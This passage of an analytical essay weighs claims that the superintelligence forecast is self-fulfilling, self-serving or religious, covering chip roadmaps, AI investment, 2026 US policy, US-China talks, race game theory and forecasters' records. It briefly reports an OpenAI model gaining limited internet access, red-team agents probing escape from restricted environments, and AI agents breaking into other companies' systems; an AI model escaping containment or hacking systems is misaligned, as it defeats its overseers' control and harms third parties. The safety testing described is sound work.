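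By the 1990s the forecast had become a timetable. The American chip industry, and later an international group, published roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would require and when. A firm that makes circuit-printing machines has to start work on a new one years before anyone can use it. It could take that risk because it expected chip makers to want the machine on the date in the roadmap, and chip makers could plan new chips because they expected the machine to be ready. A company that planned for slower progress would have fallen behind its competitors.

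Chip makers had to spend more and more to keep to the timetable because research productivity kept falling. Their need to keep raising spending is strong evidence against the idea that technology develops by its own logic.

But commitment alone wasn't enough to make a forecast come true. Intel expected its Pentium 4 processor design to reach speeds of 10 gigahertz and had every reason to make that happen, but excess heat stopped it below 4.

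A forecast about AI can attract money and competitors for a decade and still fail. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers for AI, and Britain and the United States soon started large programmes in response. The project drew funding and rivals, as O'Sullivan describes, but the computers never achieved the intelligence the planners had hoped for, and ordinary commercial machines overtook the special hardware.

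### False, self-fulfilling or self-serving

Critics often claim together that the forecast of superintelligence is false, self-fulfilling and self-serving, but each claim needs different evidence. The claim that it is false needs evidence about machines, such as obstacles that more money can't remove. The claim that it is self-fulfilling needs evidence that companies would have spent much less, and progressed much more slowly, if they had expected AI to level off. The claim that it is self-serving needs evidence of who gains from it. If critics also mean that the forecast is a deliberate strategy, they have to show that the forecasters don't believe it.

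The sociologist Robert Merton, who introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a bank run. Customers hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A forecast that is false when it is made can therefore come true because people believe it. Belief alone can cause a bank run, but superintelligence also requires a machine that works.

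Suppose investors think the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2040 is *b*, and spend accordingly. If *f*(*b*) is the real chance once they have spent the money, the forecast is accurate when *f*(*b*) = *b*. The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the world is like | Real chance if investors expect 5% | Real chance if investors expect 60% | Effect of forecasting 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
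| Superintelligence is out of reach | 0% | 0% | The forecast is wrong and wastes money |
| Money makes the difference | 5% | 60% | The forecast makes itself accurate |
| Superintelligence is likely anyway | 60% | 60% | The forecast is accurate but changes nothing |

The forecast can be self-fulfilling only in the middle row, where it is right as long as investors believe it. Someone who says superintelligence is out of reach therefore can't also say that the money will bring it about. The two claims also lead to different policies. If superintelligence is impossible, the danger is a bubble, and investors will eventually lose interest. But anyone who thinks that money can produce superintelligence and that it would be harmful has an urgent reason to stop the spending.

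O'Sullivan describes AGI as speculative fiction and future AI systems as imaginary minds, but he also says that the prophecy becomes self-fulfilling. He does not quite choose between these positions. The most charitable reading is that the money produces an industry of very large language models controlled by a few companies, rather than superintelligence. This reading is coherent and fits most of his examples, but it means the prophecy is not strictly self-fulfilling, since it changes the world without producing the superintelligence it predicts.

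Separately, he argues that executives who warn of extinction present themselves as indispensable guardians, and that executives who promise humanity's last invention can justify valuations that more ordinary claims would not support. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) likewise describes an industry with a thriving culture of overpromising, in which speculation about AGI serves corporate interests.

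O'Sullivan cites the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the dispute was about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows how much power a large funder can have over a board with a public mission. It is little help in judging whether Altman believes his forecasts, and it has no bearing on whether they are right. A forecast can benefit the person who makes it and still be correct, just as an oil company that gains from announcing a discovery may really have found oil. Some people who warn about AI also have less to gain from doing so, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology.

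### The money

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. When O'Sullivan wrote his essay, some estimates valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Reuters reported that by September 2026 the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

These figures don't show how much of the money depends on a forecast of superintelligence. Cloud companies also build data centres for customers who want to use existing models, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Valuations are a somewhat better guide than spending plans because they depend more on profits that are years away, but investors may be counting only on human-level AI. The companies' published plans don't show how much they would spend if they expected no further improvement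 in AI, which one would need to know to isolate the forecast's effect.

O'Sullivan also argues that private firms will keep the gains if AI succeeds, while the public will bear the cost of the data centres if it falls short of expectations. This is too simple, because shareholders and lenders would take the first losses. The public could still lose through expensive power lines, a wider financial crisis or government rescues, but he does not estimate how much.

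### From dominance to "super intelligence"

Official policy in the United States adopted the language of a race before it adopted the language of superintelligence. President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, describes "a race for global technology dominance" in AI (the text is in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). A month later, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) linked American leadership in AI to security and dominance "across many domains". In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributed that leadership partly to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation. These views do not depend on expecting a singularity.

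On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the order also asks for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, so the government adopted the term before defining it. O’Sullivan had complained in his essay that the public conversation moved from AI to AGI and then to superintelligence, as if each term naturally followed the last. The order seems to confirm his point, but it also makes the word less meaningful. On the same day, Trump ordered a new version of America.gov with an AI chatbot to help people find government services. Officials should now call that technology super intelligence too, though they aren't forecasting anything by renaming it.

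Trump and six technology executives also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. The document is one page long and commits the companies to four layers of control:

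- internal controls on what models can do, covering hacking and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories will work out standards among themselves, and later laws may adopt them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented the administration's preference for working with companies, rather than regulating them, as a strength.

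On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the force's purpose as keeping America in the lead. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

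The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions for the misuse of AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". But Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate the companies.

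Much of this fits O'Sullivan's account of governments that avoid regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. But he also makes the opposite complaint, that President Biden's 2023 order on AI placed its strongest duties on large future models and that Britain set up an institute to study extreme risks. So in his own examples, the expectation of very powerful AI led one president to demand information and safety tests from developers, while another relies on voluntary promises. The forecast makes AI seem more important to governments, but it doesn't determine what they do about it. The accord also addresses a problem that has already occurred. Its clause against unintended hacking follows incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

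### Talks between rivals

O'Sullivan argues that the idea of an arms race with China rules out cooperation, but the events of autumn 2026 only partly support this. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The Americans call this the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

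The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Because this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, it is hard to check and either side could easily reinterpret it.

These talks concern accidents and military use, and none of the announced terms limits how fast either country may develop AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump was freer to talk because he was confident in the American lead. If so, the fear of falling behind discourages cooperation more than competition itself does.

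### Whether anyone can slow down

People can choose to delay a technology, so progress in AI isn't inevitable in the strict sense. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, for example, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. But human cloning offers little profit and no military advantage, so these bans don't show whether companies and states would hold back from something much more valuable.

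In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the best evidence for the view that a race limits what even a cautious company will do, because Anthropic had made the promise voluntarily and withdrew it while still warning about the dangers of AI.

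Calls to slow down followed, including the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In the essay, published in September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic, whose own progress was speeding up, committed itself only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators barely slows a company, whereas the other two steps depend on rivals.

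Both companies paused some of their training. In August Anthropic said that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its own for two weeks that summer. In September it also suspended the training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. By then it had also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

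So a leading developer can stop on its own, even in the middle of a race. But the 11-day pause put little of OpenAI's competitive position at risk. At the recent pace, 11 days of progress amount to less than half a point on Epoch AI's index, and the leading model usually keeps its place for more than four times that long. OpenAI was also repairing its own security, which a company might do for purely commercial reasons. A year-long pause while rivals kept going would be a much harder test, and no leading company has tried one.

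### Incentives and who makes them

Defenders of the companies can reply that critics overstate the influence of ideology. Even without any belief in a singularity, a company may race because its customers will leave if a competitor has a better model, and a government may race because it can't be sure what its rival is doing. The table gives invented values for how good each outcome is for one company when it and a rival each decide whether to slow down.

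| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains one point by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing the executives with more modest people wouldn't help, because modest people facing the same payoffs would also race. Anthropic's decision in February fits this pattern well.

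Critics answer that these payoffs come from policy, including a government's decision not to regulate. If a government imposes a fine worth 2 points on any company that races, racing yields 2 instead of 4 when the rival slows down and 0 instead of 2 when the rival also races. Slowing down is then the better choice in both cases. Governments already shape the race through export controls, public contracts, planning permission for data centres, and rules about who pays when an AI system does harm. O'Sullivan proposes further measures, including public or cooperative ownership of computing power, proof of safety before a company may release a system, and international limits on the most dangerous research.

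A company's beliefs also affect the value it places on each outcome. If it thinks that winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage, it may value racing alone at 10 instead of 4, and a fine of 2 would no longer deter it. People with no ideology can still get caught in a race, but belief in an enormous prize makes the race much harder to leave.

The forecast of superintelligence can also help slow a race if people expect a catastrophe rather than a prize. Suppose the company believes a reckless race could destroy it along with everyone else, and so values racing alone at only 2.5. It would then prefer to slow down if its rival does, and to race only if its rival races. Companies in that situation need a reliable way to check on each other more than they need a fine.

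A national law can't solve the problem between countries, because no government sets the incentives for both the United States and China. That would take an international agreement with some means of verification. Domestic regulation is a more straightforwardly political choice. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence. VOA reports that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has vowed to oppose any international regulation that would stifle it.

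## Whether belief in the singularity is a religion or a cult

People who call belief in the singularity a religion or a cult may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The idea descends from religious thought | Signs that its authors took it from religious writers or teachings |
| It has the structure of an apocalypse | Texts that describe a corrupt world, a coming break and a purified life afterwards |
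| It does for believers what religion does | Interviews and surveys in which believers say that it gives them meaning, comfort or a community |
| Its groups behave like cults | Accounts from members and former members of charismatic authority, isolation and a high cost of leaving |

A group can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A physics laboratory whose director bullies the staff and keeps them from seeing their friends behaves like a cult, but its physics doesn't come from religion and may well be correct.

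### Where the idea came from

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) compares popular science books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He finds three elements in both: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so they can live there in purified bodies.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) also argues that Westerners expect superhuman machines and mind uploading because apocalyptic ideas pervade their culture. Kurzweil makes this more plausible by calling his work a spiritual quest and writing of the need for a new religion. Geraci contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto allows that manufactured objects can hold spiritual power. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the robots.

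The Japanese example is decent evidence that religion affects how people respond to robots. It is weaker evidence about the origin of the singularity hypothesis, since Japan and the West differ in much more than religion. Good's argument also doesn't depend on any religious premise, such as the existence of sin, souls or life after death.

The hope of defeating death has clearer religious roots. Nikolai Fedorov, the 19th-century Russian thinker who inspired cosmism, was an Orthodox Christian who thought people had a duty to resurrect their ancestors by scientific means. Kurzweil and Moravec, a roboticist whose books shaped Kurzweil's thinking, expect future computers to simulate the dead so closely that the copies would be as good as the originals. This closely resembles Fedorov's idea, but that doesn't prove either man took it from him.

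In *Le Mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia compares the singularity to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that regarded the material world as a botched creation from which secret knowledge could free the spirit. He also argues that faster computers don't by themselves lead to machines that escape human control, an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with Gnosticism.

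People may also use religious words because they have no better ones. The introduction to an interview with the anthropologist Beth Singler, Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, suggests that people reach for familiar symbols to explain what AI means. The Swiss broadcaster SRF adds that until recently only gods, angels and demons could talk to people as AI does, and only in the imagination. If so, some of the religious language around AI came after the technology and tells us little about where the forecast came from.

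### The shape of the story

Kurzweil and Moravec fit the apocalyptic pattern closely. In Geraci's reading, their corrupt world is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. They believe evolution makes a break inevitable, when machines overtake people, much as God's plan does in the Book of Revelation. They expect people then to upload their minds, live for ever and help turn the universe into an enormous thinking computer. Some of the writers Geraci discusses want less. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

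People who warn about AI fit the pattern less well. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out six stages of an apocalyptic story and applies them to AI:

1. The world is in a bad state, because human bodies and minds are flawed.
2. A prophecy promises that AI will free people from their limits.
3. A time of trial follows, as people lose their jobs and society is upended.
4. Humanity's survival is in doubt, because a superintelligence may not share human values.
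5. A rescuer appears, in this case the researcher who solves the alignment problem.
6. Utopia begins.

Thelot concludes that in both the Christian and the AI versions the cataclysm is necessary for paradise. But this combines the hopes of optimists with the fears of pessimists. Most people who warn about superintelligence want to prevent a catastrophe and don't think a better world requires one. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, which would rule out a paradise for humans.

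The six stages are also loose enough to fit warnings that turn out to be right. Thelot's secular example is an asteroid that scientists deflect at the last moment. Such an asteroid could exist, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to practise changing its path. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the apocalyptic claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. All three groups warn of a disaster, so a reader can't tell from the form of the warning which of them to believe.

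Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, finds four motifs of myth in the story of the singularity: a prophecy, a crisis of human identity, an in-between phase and a moment of salvation. He writes that the story matters for how it shapes people's expectations, whether or not a singularity ever occurs. That is a reasonable way to study a culture, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI also has to ask what the machines will do.

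In his 2015 essay *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes the two sides as rival churches. Singularitarians, in his account, hold three dogmas: superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, it may well dominate humanity, and the present generation must either prevent it or make it benign. AItheists hold that computers can never think, so there is nothing to discuss. Floridi rejects both views. He considers real machine intelligence logically possible but "utterly implausible", and thinks people should worry about how they misuse ordinary digital technology. His later article *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* repeats that it would be a mistake to deny that AI is a revolution.

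His church of Singularitarians oddly includes Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk because they worried publicly about AI, yet its dogmas leave out Kurzweil's hopes of immortality almost entirely. People who long for the singularity and people who want to prevent it agree on little except that it might happen.

Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence, and found hope at a transhumanist event and despair in an online group. She connects both moods to anxiety, because people who hope for a transformed future are also troubled by the present. Her work shows that the apocalyptic reading describes real people and not only a few bestselling books, but it can't show how many people in AI research feel the same way.

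### What believers get from it

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that one can view AI as a millenarian project, looking forward to a transformed world, because human-level machines always seem to lie in the future. This view concerns the goal of the research, and we would have to look at believers' lives to tell whether the expectation also serves them as a religion.

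Michael Latzer, a media researcher at the University of Zurich, thinks digital technology as a whole has taken over some of religion's functions. The ones he lists in *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion* include giving life meaning, helping people cope with uncertainty, holding communities together and explaining what people can't otherwise explain. He grants that this techno-religion has no official church, ordained ministers or gods. He calls the everyday version "implicit" because it looks religious to an observer whether or not its users see it that way.

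This makes his claim hard to test, because a user's denial that her phone has anything to do with religion doesn't count against it. Under a definition this broad, football clubs and political parties could also count as religions. Latzer has better evidence when he cites a study of Silicon Valley by Carolyn Chen, who found that technology companies give their workers the purpose, recognition and community that families, churches and unions once did. But people can find meaning in a job at a technology company without expecting a singularity.

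Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025), in *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, surveyed 1,078 Swiss internet users aged 14 and over between 2 June and 27 August 2025. The respondents came from two online panels and answered in German, French or Italian. The researchers weighted the answers to match the country's online population and report a margin of error of about three percentage points.

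Forty-five percent of respondents agreed that there will be general-purpose AI applications "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life", while 28 percent disagreed and 27 percent did not know. Of those who agreed, 59 percent expected such systems within five years, which is about 27 percent of the whole sample.

SRF reported this result as 45 percent believing in a future superintelligence, and presented it as evidence that quasi-religious faith in AI had spread far beyond Silicon Valley. Latzer and colleagues call the technology artificial general intelligence instead. The survey item falls between the usual meanings of the two terms, because it requires machines to be better than people but doesn't say by how much. It also doesn't mention self-improvement or a break in history, so a respondent could agree with it and still reject the singularity hypothesis.

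Nor does agreement imply hope of salvation. When the researchers asked all respondents how such systems would affect humanity, 60 percent expected a negative effect and only 17 percent a positive one. The more distinctly transhumanist beliefs were much rarer:

| Belief about technologies that combine nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| They can develop people's physical and mental abilities | 21% |
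| They can significantly exceed the progress of biological evolution | 19% |
| People have a moral duty to use them | 14% |
| They can solve almost all of society's problems | 8% |

If belief in superior machines were part of a common faith, one would expect the other beliefs to be nearly as popular. Two of them have also become less popular since 2023, even as generative AI spread. The share who thought these technologies could solve almost everything fell from 13 to 8 percent, and the share who thought they could develop human abilities from 27 to 21 percent. SRF also wrote that a quarter of regular ChatGPT users expected to surpass biological evolution with the help of this technology, but the question was about the four combined fields, not ChatGPT.

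The survey's direct measures of everyday religion are weaker still. Twenty-five percent said they begin and end their days with their favourite digital services, which the researchers count as ritual, though this definition would also cover habits such as brushing one's teeth. Sixteen percent reported trust in a service that makes everyday life easier, which the researchers count as a transcendent experience, though many people could say the same of their bank. Two items come closer to religion. Twenty-three percent sometimes felt that a higher, inexplicable power controlled the suggestions they received, down from 30 percent in 2023, and 8 percent said these services helped them understand their purpose in life. Since the question covered everything from WhatsApp to meditation apps, neither figure measures faith in superintelligence.

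### Whether the groups are cults

In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil in front of hundreds of enthusiasts at the 2008 Singularity Summit, when he thought the movement was a harmless joke. ChatGPT and the technology billionaires' closeness to President Trump changed his mind, and he now wants people to scrutinise and expose it. He praises Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which he says helped him see the singularity as a product of capitalism, in which people who already have money and power also want more intelligence, more territory and endless life. Becker describes an ideology of technological salvation that appeals to its followers partly because it promises transcendence.

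Horgan uses the word "cult" for ambitions he finds dangerous and absurd. He doesn't describe leaders who control their followers' lives or members who can't leave, and his case against the billionaires would be no weaker without the word. Showing that a particular group is a cult would require evidence about how it treats its members.

Some of the evidence concerns OpenAI. According to taz's *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird* (2026), Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, saw himself as a kind of spiritual leader and had employees chant "Feel the AGI!" Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. That was a high cost of leaving, though banks and software firms have also used harsh contracts. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.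 Its staff are free to see whomever they like, and several have left to found or join competitors.

A few groups openly call themselves churches. The Turing Church, which SRF describes as an extreme case, hopes to create God through technology and has a Discord server and a newsletter. taz reports that the Church of AI wants to build an agent that supports, cares for and controls its members. Some people have therefore made AI into a religion, but there is no sign that these groups have much influence on the companies that build it.

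The rationalist community is a more serious case. In Berkeley, some of its members have shared houses, employers and friends, so anyone who fell out with the group could lose all three. The worst outcome was the Zizians, a small circle around a blogger known as Ziz, who combined militant veganism with a private theory of the mind and an extreme reading of decision theory. US authorities have linked the circle to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a landlord, a Border Patrol agent and two people from the circle.

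The Zizians show that someone can use ideas from the rationalist community to draw people into a violent group, but not how often this happens. To find out, a researcher would have to count the community's members and its abusive groups, then compare the rate with that among other young people who live and work closely together. Other rationalists had fallen out with the Zizians and warned about them before the killings of 2025, so it would be wrong to treat them as typical of the community.

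They were not the only such group. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, asked in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" Brennan partly blames the community's promise that better thinking will let ordinary people save the world, and groups whose members had few ties to anyone outside. Brennan's essay is better evidence for the cult charge than anything in Horgan's.

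Rationalists have written about this danger for years. In "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an inspiring goal will drift towards conformity unless its members keep resisting it. In another essay, he described how a failed prediction can make a group more extreme, because the doubters leave first and the remaining members no longer hear from them. He also wrote about Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but much less often when even one other person gave the right answer.

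Reading about conformity doesn't make people immune to it, as Brennan's examples show. But cults usually discourage members from asking whether they are in one. Rationalists and effective altruists publish such criticism of their own communities, and *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* appeared on a forum run by the people it criticises. The evidence better fits a community in which some abusive groups have formed than one large cult.

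### Thiel's Antichrist

Most of these writers have to uncover religious ideas beneath secular language, but Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, states his openly. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and The Guardian later published extracts from recordings. Thiel, who is a Christian, argued that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to keep people safe. He said that people in earlier centuries might have imagined the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but that today it would be someone who wants to stop science, and he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

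Thiel reverses the usual criticism. Thelot compares people who warn about AI to the prophets of an apocalypse, whereas Thiel casts them as its villain. Anyone who accepts Thiel's theology has a reason to distrust any proposal for restraint before looking at the evidence for it, and the more alarming the evidence, the more suspicious the proposal will seem.

Thiel is also a poor example of faith in the singularity. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times, he compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and expected it to fall short of transforming society completely. He uses the most openly religious language in the debate to defend technological progress in general, and he doesn't seem to expect a singularity.

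Even without the Antichrist, a government could use the fear of catastrophe to justify tyranny, and some proposals support his worry. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) describes a paper in which Bostrom considers how a state might stop anyone from using an extremely dangerous technology. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officials would watch anyone who behaved suspiciously. Bostrom estimated the cost at less than 1 percent of the world's economic output and gave the tags a deliberately Orwellian name. But inspecting large data centres would intrude on far fewer people, so the danger of tyranny depends on which restraint a government chooses.

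### What a religious origin can show

Thelot concludes from the parallels that the warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. This is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the evidence for it.

A theory's resemblance to religious doctrine, or its proponent's faith, doesn't make it false, as the history of the Big Bang shows. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle preferred a universe without a beginning and disliked the theory's resemblance to the biblical creation. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every direction in the sky, which the Big Bang theory explained much better than Hoyle's theory did.

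An idea's origin can still weaken one kind of evidence for it, the fact that people believe it. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, or odds of 1 to 4, and a group of experts then predicts that it will arrive. If the experts are twice as likely to predict this when it is true as when it is false, the odds double to 2 to 4, and the probability rises to 33 percent. But if they would have predicted it either way, because they find apocalyptic stories irresistible, their prediction provides no information and the probability stays at 20 percent.

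The religious explanation can therefore cancel the support that the experts' opinion would have given, but it can't push the probability below 20 percent. It also doesn't affect other evidence. METR's measurements at Anthropic, for example, don't become less accurate because some of the people who care about them hope to live for ever.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes a more careful version of the argument, that religious narratives may lead Toby Ord to overemphasise the danger from AI compared with climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. He may well be wrong, but a critic has to show that the evidence supports different numbers before religious bias becomes a useful explanation of why he chose these.

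Geraci avoids the fallacy. He argues that, whether or not the predictions in popular books on AI are accurate, the public should discuss the books' religious element because it affects which research attracts funding and how people imagine robots. His argument bears on the project of building such machines and does not assess the forecast.

### The record of dated forecasts

Floridi makes a more damaging charge, that the belief is irrefutable, "like all views based on faith". Like O'Sullivan, he complains that its supporters choose safely distant dates for the singularity. He wishes they were as bold as Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, who predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996 and promised to eat his words if it didn't. Metcalfe kept his promise in 1997 by liquefying his article in a food processor and drinking it.

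Kurzweil had already made such a commitment in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $10,000 from each side going to charity. In this test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The bet has detailed rules, including long interviews by several judges, that make the result hard to dispute.

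In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and found 86 percent entirely or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, rated only about four in ten true or mostly true. One clear failure was the prediction that people would create most text by speaking to their computers. His predictions for 2019 did worse, and a later group of volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

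Many of Kurzweil's claims were testable, and many of those turned out to be wrong. His response lends Floridi's charge some support. Mareš reports that, despite these failures, Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity around 2045. But the 2029 prediction looks much less eccentric now than it did when he made it.

Sympathetic outsiders can also judge predictions too generously. Mareš calls Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years "remarkably prescient" in view of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was not a superhuman intelligence in 2023, and Vinge's prediction that the human era would end shortly afterwards did not come true either. If ChatGPT counts as fulfilling the prediction, almost any progress in AI would have counted.

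*AI 2027* treated its forecasts more strictly. The scenario, published in April 2025, gave numbers for what AI would achieve within months. For example, it predicted a score of 85 percent on a well-known set of programming problems by the middle of that year, and the best published result was about 75 percent. A self-assessment in early 2026 found that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the other predictions were roughly on course. At that pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive about a year later.

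They graded their own predictions, and could have been lenient in judging the ones that weren't measured. But anyone can check the benchmark scores, and a group that wanted to protect a prophecy would be unlikely to announce that events were moving a third more slowly than it had predicted.

Changing a date isn't enough to show an open mind, since failed prophets do it too. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when nothing happened his followers settled on 22 October of the same year. Open-minded forecasters will move a date earlier or later in response to evidence, before the deadline passes. Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's co-writers, moved his estimate for AGI later during 2025, to around 2030, and his group moved its dates earlier again in 2026 as new measurements came in.

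Forecasts on the site Metaculus show a similar pattern. In 2020 its users' median date for the first general AI system was decades away. By the start of 2025 the median was about 2031, and by the end of that year it was about 2033. These users include sceptics as well as believers, so the figures are weak evidence of how believers think. But they show that people can treat the arrival of AGI as an ordinary uncertain event and revise their forecasts in either direction.

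Individuals have also changed their minds. In 2020, Current Affairs cited Yoshua Bengio as a leading researcher who thought superintelligence was a minor concern. He reversed his position in 2023, after systems such as ChatGPT improved much faster than he had expected, and he now campaigns for strict safeguards.

The sceptics' forecasts have had mixed results. In 2015, Floridi bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test, before 16 July 2018, and none did. But in a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Horgan maintains that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, although drugs that help the immune system attack tumours have come into wide use since 2011 and won their discoverers a Nobel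 Prize.

Some arguments for taking superintelligence seriously cannot be tested this way. Current Affairs compares them to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs anything they give up by believing. If an infinitesimal chance of extinction is enough to make AI the most important issue of our time, no evidence could make it less important. The comparison does not apply to people who, like Ord, put the risk at one in ten, because evidence could lower that estimate enough to change what they recommend.

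The charge of unfalsifiability applies best to the most cautious version of the hypothesis. Chalmers allows centuries and makes exceptions for events such as a war or a ban, so no observation in the near future could refute him. Kurzweil's version is much less careful and therefore much easier to test. His bet with Kapor comes due in 2029.

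## The TESCREAL critique: one ideology with roots in eugenics

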